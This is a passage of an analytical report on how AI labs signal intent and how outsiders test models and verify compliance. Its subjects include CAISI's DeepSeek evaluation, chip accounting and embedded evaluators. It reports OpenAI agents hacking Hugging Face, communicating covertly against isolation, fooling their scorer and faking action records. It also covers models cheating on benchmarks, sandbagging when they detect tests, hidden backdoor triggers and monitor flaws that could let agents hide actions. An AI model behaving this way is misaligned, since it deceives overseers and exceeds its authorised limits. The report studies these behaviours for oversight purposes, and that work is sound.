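|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than none. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender is unwilling to bear a higher cost. Only reducible costs made a threat more believable at both levels. For instalment costs, the difference between the highest cost and no cost was small enough to be due to chance.

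It is risky to conclude that reducible costs are the best kind. None of the four threats in the "no cost" column carried a cost, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios seems to have mattered a good deal. Participants also knew the exact cost, whereas a government watching a foreign lab has to guess it.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon reached a more encouraging result in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. They ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both tying hands and sinking costs influenced how leaders and the public judged a state's resolve. The result may differ from that of Quek's game because survey participants gave their opinions, while players in the game had to act on theirs.

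People's existing views of a sender can keep them from believing its signals of peaceful intent. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, while hawkish participants tended to dismiss Iran's concessions, so the signals widened the disagreement between the two groups. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) found that a representative sample of Americans took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted their conciliatory ones.

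Some of this doubt is reasonable, because a state more often gains by hiding hostile intentions than by faking them. An aggressive act is therefore usually better evidence of a state's intentions than a friendly one. But the hawks' response to Iran looks more like Jervis's first hypothesis, that people fit new information to what they already believe. The participants were ordinary citizens, so the results may not hold for officials who study a rival for years. If they do, a lab that wants to reassure a suspicious foreign government should expect the most sceptical officials there to change their minds last.

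### GPT-4 and Claude

Developers have already taken several costly steps that outsiders could read as signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently than governments do.

In the full study, published in October 2023, CSET compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their models. OpenAI accompanied GPT-4 with a "system card", a long document describing the model's dangers and the company's attempts to reduce them. The card took time and money to produce and exposed faults that OpenAI could have kept quiet about. CSET thought the card was less effective as a signal because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, which led competitors to rush out their own products.

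OpenAI may have published the GPT-4 system card to help users and other developers understand the risks. It may also have acted out of self-interest, because disclosing faults early can protect a company from later criticism, and warning about a powerful model also advertises its power. The months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 do not show how much each motive mattered, because a model that misbehaved less would also sell better.

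Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A CSET study treated the delay as a signal of restraint, since Anthropic had given up revenue and the chance to be first. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the comparison with Anthropic hurt OpenAI.

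A less generous reading is that Anthropic was a small company without enough computing power to serve millions of users, and that its caution appealed to the investors and researchers it wanted to attract. The delay also looks like a bigger sacrifice now than it would have then. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI's staff, so Anthropic may have expected to lose very little by waiting. That would make the delay weaker evidence of good intentions, because the strength of a signal depends on how much its sender expected to lose when it made the decision.

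### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This was a clear attempt to limit its own future choices. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

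In Anthropic's defense, a pause by one careful lab might do little except let less careful ones overtake it. Openly withdrawing a promise is also more honest than leaving it in place with no intention of keeping it. The argument against Anthropic is that the pledge reassured people while a pause was a distant possibility, and the company removed it as it was becoming harder to keep.

Either way, the pledge bound Anthropic less than it appeared to. Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, and it had no deposit with an outsider to lose. The main penalty was damage to its reputation, while the commercial value of staying at the frontier had grown enormously since 2023. This is a small version of the power shift problem. The new policy requires less of the company, which makes it easier to believe but less reassuring. Anthropic has not promised to pause in a close race, when pauses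 matter most.

### Withheld models and pauses in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because attackers might misuse it. This decision cost the company sales, but it may also have saved scarce computing power, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is also an effective way to advertise it.

Different audiences could also read the decision differently. Staff at an American hospital could be grateful that criminals did not have the model. A Chinese official who knew of the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos might see keeping the model from the public more as guarding a weapon than as showing restraint.

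OpenAI's pauses followed a public failure in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

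OpenAI may have accepted delays in a close race because it took the danger seriously. It may also have acted out of self-interest, to limit its legal and political trouble, and few customers would want an agent that ignored its limits. The August pause is weak evidence of good intentions, because a careless company would probably also have paused after an embarrassing incident. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and could have tried to release the model anyway.

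How convincing a developer's restraint is also depends on what it stops doing. If it withholds a model from customers but keeps using it for research, it loses revenue while its lead may grow, and an aggressive developer might accept that. Stopping training and internal use would set an aggressive developer back more, because it needs both to get ahead. After another agent got round its internet controls in September, OpenAI said it would stop training its most capable models, testing them and using them with software tools, according to the Press Trust of India. This kind of restraint is more convincing, but rivals could not confirm it without access to OpenAI's computers.

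## What can testing a model show about its developer's capabilities?

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer keeps its promises, but they can test any model it releases. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared to be about two months behind.

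### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 itself on cloud servers, so DeepSeek could not see the questions or substitute a different model. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A much lower score would have suggested a mistake in the set-up. But the check was narrow, because GPQA-Diamond questions need short answers, while some of the other tests require a model to work with software tools for a long time.

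The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains. Models had to solve hacking puzzles, fix faults in real software, answer science questions, work out abstract patterns and solve three sets of maths competition problems. In PortBench, they had to rewrite programs in another programming language. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions stay private so that developers can't train on them. CAISI built one, PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote the other, a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. It calls the set of puzzles used here "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen them.

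CAISI also gave every model the same basic software tools and a fixed budget, since a model can often do better if it works for longer. The budget for a hacking puzzle or a PortBench task was one million "weighted tokens". CAISI explained in a later report that output tokens count in full, unique input tokens count at 23%, and all input, including repeats, counts at another 2%. A model that wrote 500,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 1 million were unique, would use 500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens.

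| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
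| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **All domains** | **CAISI's scale, in points** | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

### Putting every model on one scale

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in maths but solved less than half as many hacking puzzles. To combine such different results, CAISI used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The chance p that a model solves a task is:

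p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI used software to search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results it had for 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

CAISI then converted the abilities into points, so that 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4:

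10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of GPT-5.5's odds to V4's is probably between 11 and 18.

The same lead can look small or large depending on the difficulty of the tasks:

| Task | V4's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance |
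|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 10% | 61% |
| Average | 50% | 85% |

GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times V4's on each of these three tasks, but the odds ratio calculated from their average scores, 85% and 50%, is only about 5.5. The real scores on the hacking puzzles, 71% and 32%, give an odds ratio of about 5, so they do not contradict CAISI's figure of 14.

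The formula assumes that each model has a single level of ability. It cannot describe a model that is excellent at maths and poor at hacking, so V4's 800 points are a compromise between its strengths and weaknesses.

### How 800 points became eight months

To express the score gap in months, CAISI looked for an older American model with about the same ability. V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, eight months before V4.

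When CAISI applied the same method to DeepSeek's benchmark results, on which V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, it got a gap of two months. But DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trailed the leading models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger. DeepSeek's written estimate was therefore closer to CAISI's own than the two months implied by the benchmarks it chose.

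A modest change in V4's score would change the estimated lag considerably. If GPT-5 was also at about 800 points, American models gained roughly 200 points between August 2025 and February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. That is about 33 points a month, so an error of 100 points would change the estimate by three months. CAISI's margin of 28 points corresponds to less than one month, but it does not account for the possibility that a different set of tests would have produced a different score.

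### Did CAISI choose the right tests?

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who follow open-weight models closely, attributed the large gap to three benchmarks. CAISI had run only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest, PortBench was private, and CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

The table supports Brand and Lambert's main point. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the three benchmarks they criticised and by no more than 7 on the other six. CAISI weighted each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. If that rule applied to just these nine benchmarks, those three would carry half the total weight.

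But the other six are poor at separating strong models. All three models in the table scored above 90% on every maths test, so those tests could not have shown a large gap even if there was one. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are also the only two tests that DeepSeek could not easily have trained on, so leaving them out would remove the best protection against inflated scores.

The other two complaints are less serious. CAISI scored every model on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way, so its method did not necessarily favour the American ones. The hacking estimate adds some uncertainty, but UK AISI got a similar result with its own tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI placed V4 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow cyber tests, which implies a lag of about five to eight months.

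Brand and Lambert preferred Epoch AI's index. Since DeepSeek released R1, the gap on that index has been roughly three to seven months. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that the index also uses item response theory. The two organisations use closely related statistical methods, so their disagreement probably comes in large part from their choice of tests.

CAISI's later work shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Its July assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which put the overall lag at six months, left out abstract reasoning and added a second hacking test. GLM-5.2 and V4 were tested on eight of the same benchmarks and scored within about two points of each other on seven. The apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six may therefore owe more to the change in tests than to progress by Chinese labs.

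### Is the US government a fair judge?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It contrasted CAISI's finding that the gap was widening with the Artificial Analysis index, which showed a roughly constant gap. The suspicion is reasonable, because NIST says that CAISI's job includes assessing "adversary AI systems" and describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

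CAISI chose its tests in advance, which makes it harder to bias the results, and it published some findings that favoured DeepSeek. It compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Politics may have more influence on what the government publishes, and when. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the government did not release the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. If so, officials had direct evidence about R1 at the height of the January 2025 panic, while the public had to wait until September for a report.

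Outsiders could check CAISI's work more easily if they had the result for each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such data, which can reveal whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or something else, such as the ability to handle its format. CAISI could publish which PortBench tasks each model passed without publishing the tasks themselves. Critics could then apply their own weights to the results and check whether they still got eight months.

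### The earlier test of Kimi K2 Thinking

In December 2025, CAISI (2025) published a simpler evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. The evaluation used eight benchmarks in four domains and did not give a combined score or a lag in months. CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

Reporting a separate score for each test leaves more of the judgement to the reader. Moonshot's K2 Thinking scored 93.1 on one set of maths problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8. On Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Someone could cite the maths result to claim that Moonshot had caught up, or the Cybench result to claim that it was far behind.

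Reporting a single number prevents that kind of selective quotation but hides differences between subjects. For this reason, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objected to describing the gap between open and closed models as one distance. A government worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the two hacking scores than from an average that includes school maths.

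### Leaked questions

A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, and it can also look up the answers during a test. According to NIST, CAISI read records of its tests on Cybench's 40 tasks and found three cases in which GPT-5 used an answer it found online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did so. Both models are American, so the cheating could have exaggerated the American lead if left uncorrected. NIST advises testers to read such records, close loopholes and state clearly what a model is allowed to do.

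Held-out questions reduce the problem, but they do not stay secret forever. CAISI tests closed American models through online services, so each test sends private questions to outside operators, who could in principle record them. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, which avoids this risk.

Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a private test. Lambert suspects that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American labs do, but he thinks it is naive to attribute their success to this alone. He says that labs buy practice tasks from specialist suppliers, and that labs that trail the leaders get them later at a steep discount. A model trained on thousands of program-rewriting tasks may get better at rewriting programs, but its PortBench score may still overstate its ability at other work.

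### When a score is too low

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and small changes in how it is done can noticeably affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths, it used a prompt from the developer that asked the model for its explanation, answer and confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

Brand and Lambert criticised both CAISI and Epoch AI for giving models such simple tools. Developers often train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and customers use them that way. Brand and Lambert also pointed out that some benchmarks suggest AI cannot yet move an application into another programming language, although Bun, a large programming tool, had recently been moved in this way. However, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, so that benchmark does not support such a strong conclusion.

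CAISI used the same tools and budgets for every model to make the comparison fair. Brand and Lambert would rather let each model use familiar tools, which would better show what each can do at its best. It's unclear whether this would help V4 more than GPT-5.5. Brand thinks open models are closer to the leaders than Lambert does.

Some models can tell a test from real use, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that this had become more common. Such a model may behave more safely during a test than it would with customers. It may also perform below its real ability, either because its training happened to reward this or because its developer wanted it to look less capable, perhaps to avoid export controls.

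Statistics can catch some of these cases. A strong model should usually solve easy tasks, so *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that a model is surprising if it fails them but passes much harder ones, even if its total score is ordinary. The model could have seen leaked answers to the hard questions or underperformed on the easy ones. But a model that underperformed slightly on every task would look like a weaker model.

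### Three readings of one model

Test results can be ambiguous even when a developer cooperates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours) but did not consider them robust.

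The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals over 18 months of progress, more than twice the lag CAISI estimated for V4. An observer who used the lowest reading for an American model and the highest for a Chinese one could wrongly rank China ahead of the United States.

Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, partly because measurements of it are so imprecise. For example, one government could base its plans on METR's figure of 11 hours and another on METR's figure of 270 hours.

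### From the model to the developer

Testing a public model gives only a lower bound on the capabilities of the developer's best model. Even if testers had measured V4 perfectly, they would have known only what DeepSeek's public model could do in April 2026, and DeepSeek might already have had a better one. Similarly, a rival who tested ChatGPT in 2022 would have missed GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

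Unreleased models affect the estimated lag in both directions, because American labs have them too:

real lag = public lag + time Americans hold models back − time Chinese labs hold models back

With a public lag of eight months, and hypothetical release delays of three months for American labs and one month for Chinese labs, the real lag would be ten months. If the delays were reversed, it would be six months. Testing can measure only the public lag, not the delays.

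A model's score can also overstate what its developer could do alone. If DeepSeek distilled part of V4's ability from American models, it might struggle to make the next advance without access to stronger models. Testers also can't tell from the score how many failed attempts came before the model, or whether the lab has enough chips to serve millions of customers.

Repeated tests are more informative than a single test because they give a new developer a track record. In CAISI's tests on SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's R1 fixed 25% of the software faults, the updated R1 45%, V3.1 55% and V4 Pro 74%. The benchmark is public, so some of the rise may come from training on similar problems. Still, three successive improvements in about fifteen months are unlikely to be luck, and they are a better guide to DeepSeek's next model than V4 Pro's score alone.

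The latest results fit that record. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026, close to the 79% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5 six months earlier. The scores are only roughly comparable because the scoring methods differ, but DeepSeek clearly improved on the puzzles that had contributed so much to V4's poor result.

### What a model's behaviour reveals about its maker

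Testing shows how a model behaves, but developers with different motives could produce the same behaviour. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political slant by asking it questions in four languages and measuring how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

A stronger slant in foreign languages would be more likely if Moonshot had built the model mainly to influence foreigners. The result fits better with Moonshot following Chinese censorship rules at home, or training the model on Chinese text already shaped by those rules. Moonshot could still have political aims, since a slant on subjects outside CAISI's questions would not have affected the score.

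Weak security is similarly hard to interpret. In 2025, CAISI found that attackers could easily hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models. But in July 2026, none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded in hijacking GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese lab. The difference suggests that DeepSeek's weakness came from its own priorities or lack of skill, rather than from a deliberate Chinese policy. The tests can't establish whether priorities or skill was the cause.

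A developer with hostile aims could also train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular situation. Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model did something harmful once in every 10,000 uses, 1,000 random tests would have only about a 10% chance of catching it:

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

If a model misbehaves in about 1 in 10,000 random tests, testers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour appeared only after a secret phrase, they might run millions of tests without finding it. A clean result is therefore evidence against common forms of misbehaviour but does little to rule out a carefully hidden one.

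Asking the model about its developer's plans would not help much. The model can repeat claims from its training data or make up an answer, and it may have no information about decisions that executives made in private.

Even if testers did find a hidden behaviour, they would still have to work out who put it there. The developer's leaders might have ordered it, an employee acting alone might have added it, or an outsider might have planted it in text that the developer collected from the internet.

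## What could inspectors establish that testing cannot?

No outside tester could have examined the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It was a research prototype that OpenAI used internally and never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, made up only about 5% of the agents involved.

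Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer's own staff are using the model. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors every use of a model and how it responds to warnings. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a developer, with continuing access to its models and staff. Apollo wanted to become one, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

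With enough access, inspectors could find out what unreleased models a developer has, how much compute it has, what it uses its chips for, and what rules and orders its staff follow. They could count chips without reading any code, but they would need documents and interviews to learn what orders staff follow.

### How the methods work

Verification means checking a declared fact or a promise by means that do not rest on the declarer's word. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart reviewed the options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, with the United States and China in mind. The main methods have different blind spots:

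| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting and supply records | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is used for | Counting could start now, but chips that report their own location need better security |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of the computing | Available now, but weak against a state that hides its sites |
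| On-site inspection | False declarations and removed chips | Sites nobody has declared | Could start at once, with permission |
| Checks on training workloads | A large training run hidden among other jobs | Training spread thinly over many sites | Mostly needs years of development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and orders | Anything staff don't know or won't say | Ready, with a long history in other fields |
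| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, incidents and weak safeguards | Whatever the developer withholds | First trials in 2026 |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which lets separate sites work as one. The chips come from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors could start with factory records. They would then count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave.

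Inspectors could also help verify where chips are by timing their answers to messages from servers around the world. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 2 milliseconds must be less than 200 km from the server. The chip could delay its answer to seem farther away, but it could not answer faster than the signal travels. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place, so the chips would need strong protection against tampering.

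Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out how they are being used. In compute accounting, a data centre records every job, and inspectors check that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a banned one. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 3 million chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (10,000 chips × 720 hours). If inspectors can confirm how the centre used 95% of them, only 360,000 remain unexplained, too few for a banned run. But ten such centres would have 3.6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a banned run if the developer could split the training across all ten. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

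To check a centre's records, inspectors could repeat a random sample of its jobs and compare the results. If 50 of 1,000 recorded jobs were false, repeating 45 of them would give about a 90% chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

If only 5 jobs were false, the chance would fall to about 20%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones. Inspectors would also need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which would be hard to arrange between rivals.

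Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside, a method Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising. During training, chips constantly send one another corrections to the model's weights, but chips that serve customers mostly send out text. A group of 128 chips writing a million tokens a second, at about 5 bytes each, would need an outside connection of only 5 megabytes a second. One full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters might be 200 gigabytes, which would take 11 hours to send at that speed, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. Developers could compress the corrections or send them less often, so the limit would have to be strict. But inspectors could enforce it with small changes to existing technology and without seeing any code.

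### The trade-off between transparency and security

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreement is worth 20 to each of two rivals, and each will sign only if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching the other cheating. Counting chips would expose secrets worth only 5, but its 30% chance of catching cheating would be too low. Reading all the code would give a 90% chance but expose secrets worth 50, which is more than either rival would gain from the agreement. They could agree only if there were a method in between, such as one with a 70% chance that exposed secrets worth 15.

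Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that such a method exists for AI. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and it is used in so much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons, but to check an AI model they might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner plans to use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency.

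One proposal is for governments to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI instead of trying to control the technology itself. It follows the example of long-range rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space rockets still launched from above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart.

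A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards for military AI systems, such as separate hardware or a digital watermark, and impose stricter conditions on non-members. Companies might join to charge governments more, avoid losing markets, or get state help with compliance costs.

One weakness of the plan is that a state could leave the watermark off an AI weapon and pass it off as civilian. Vaynman and Volpe argue that early openness makes later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. They also assume that major advances will be fairly visible because companies lead the field. OpenAI's prototype shows the risk of relying on that assumption, since outsiders learned of it only after it had caused serious trouble.

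Scher and Thiergart describe technology that could make the trade-off less severe. One proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would compare the chip's memory with the declared job and could confirm a match without revealing the contents. If anyone tampered with the processor, its casing could destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. In the invented example, a device that kept the 90% chance of catching a cheat but reduced the exposed secrets from 50 to 10 would make an agreement possible.

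Similar technology could make model tests more trustworthy. A "trusted execution environment" is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It could confirm that the model under test is the one the developer uses, without revealing the model's weights to the testers.

Scher and Thiergart admit that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research and that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. For now, Vaynman and Volpe are largely right about checks on what developers train, but less persuasive about counting chips, which reveals much less. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and will accept physical inspections where the technology falls short, while Vaynman and Volpe think the obstacles would remain whatever the political conditions.

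Governments can also try confidence-building measures, which are smaller steps to reduce suspicion. In the same collection, Karl Mueller suggests talks between the United States and China on shared risks, as well as technology exchanges between their companies. These involve the same trade-off between openness and security. Mueller expects rewards to work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

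Verification could also set off a sprint if it confirmed that a rival was close, as Tan warned. Tan proposes that rivals agree in advance to share the winner's gains, so that coming second is less disastrous.

### What investigators found at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days there. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to give them more complete data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

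OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record by appearing to run one command while running another.

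The investigators also reconstructed what OpenAI had done beforehand, though partly from the company's own statements. On 26 June agents gained full control of an internal software store and were already using it to leave one another messages. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, and it paused some tests and replaced the store. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were using the replacement to communicate. Outsiders could not have learned this from testing a model, and it helps show how well the company handled a warning.

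The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in at the company, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, although *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express says the episode lasted two months. The investigators had to take OpenAI's word that nothing important had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

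They also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between data sets and often accepted the attackers' view of events. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous". The team did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out. Future inspectors will probably have the same problem, since a large developer produces more records than people can read. They could reduce the risk by using a model from a different company.

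METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that some drafting and editing decisions were affected by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions.

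Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The company said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

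To investigate such an incident fully, METR wants to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That search could show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded the behaviour.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

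In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

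OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Apollo will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

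METR's terms at Anthropic are noticeably broader than Apollo's at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with some exceptions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
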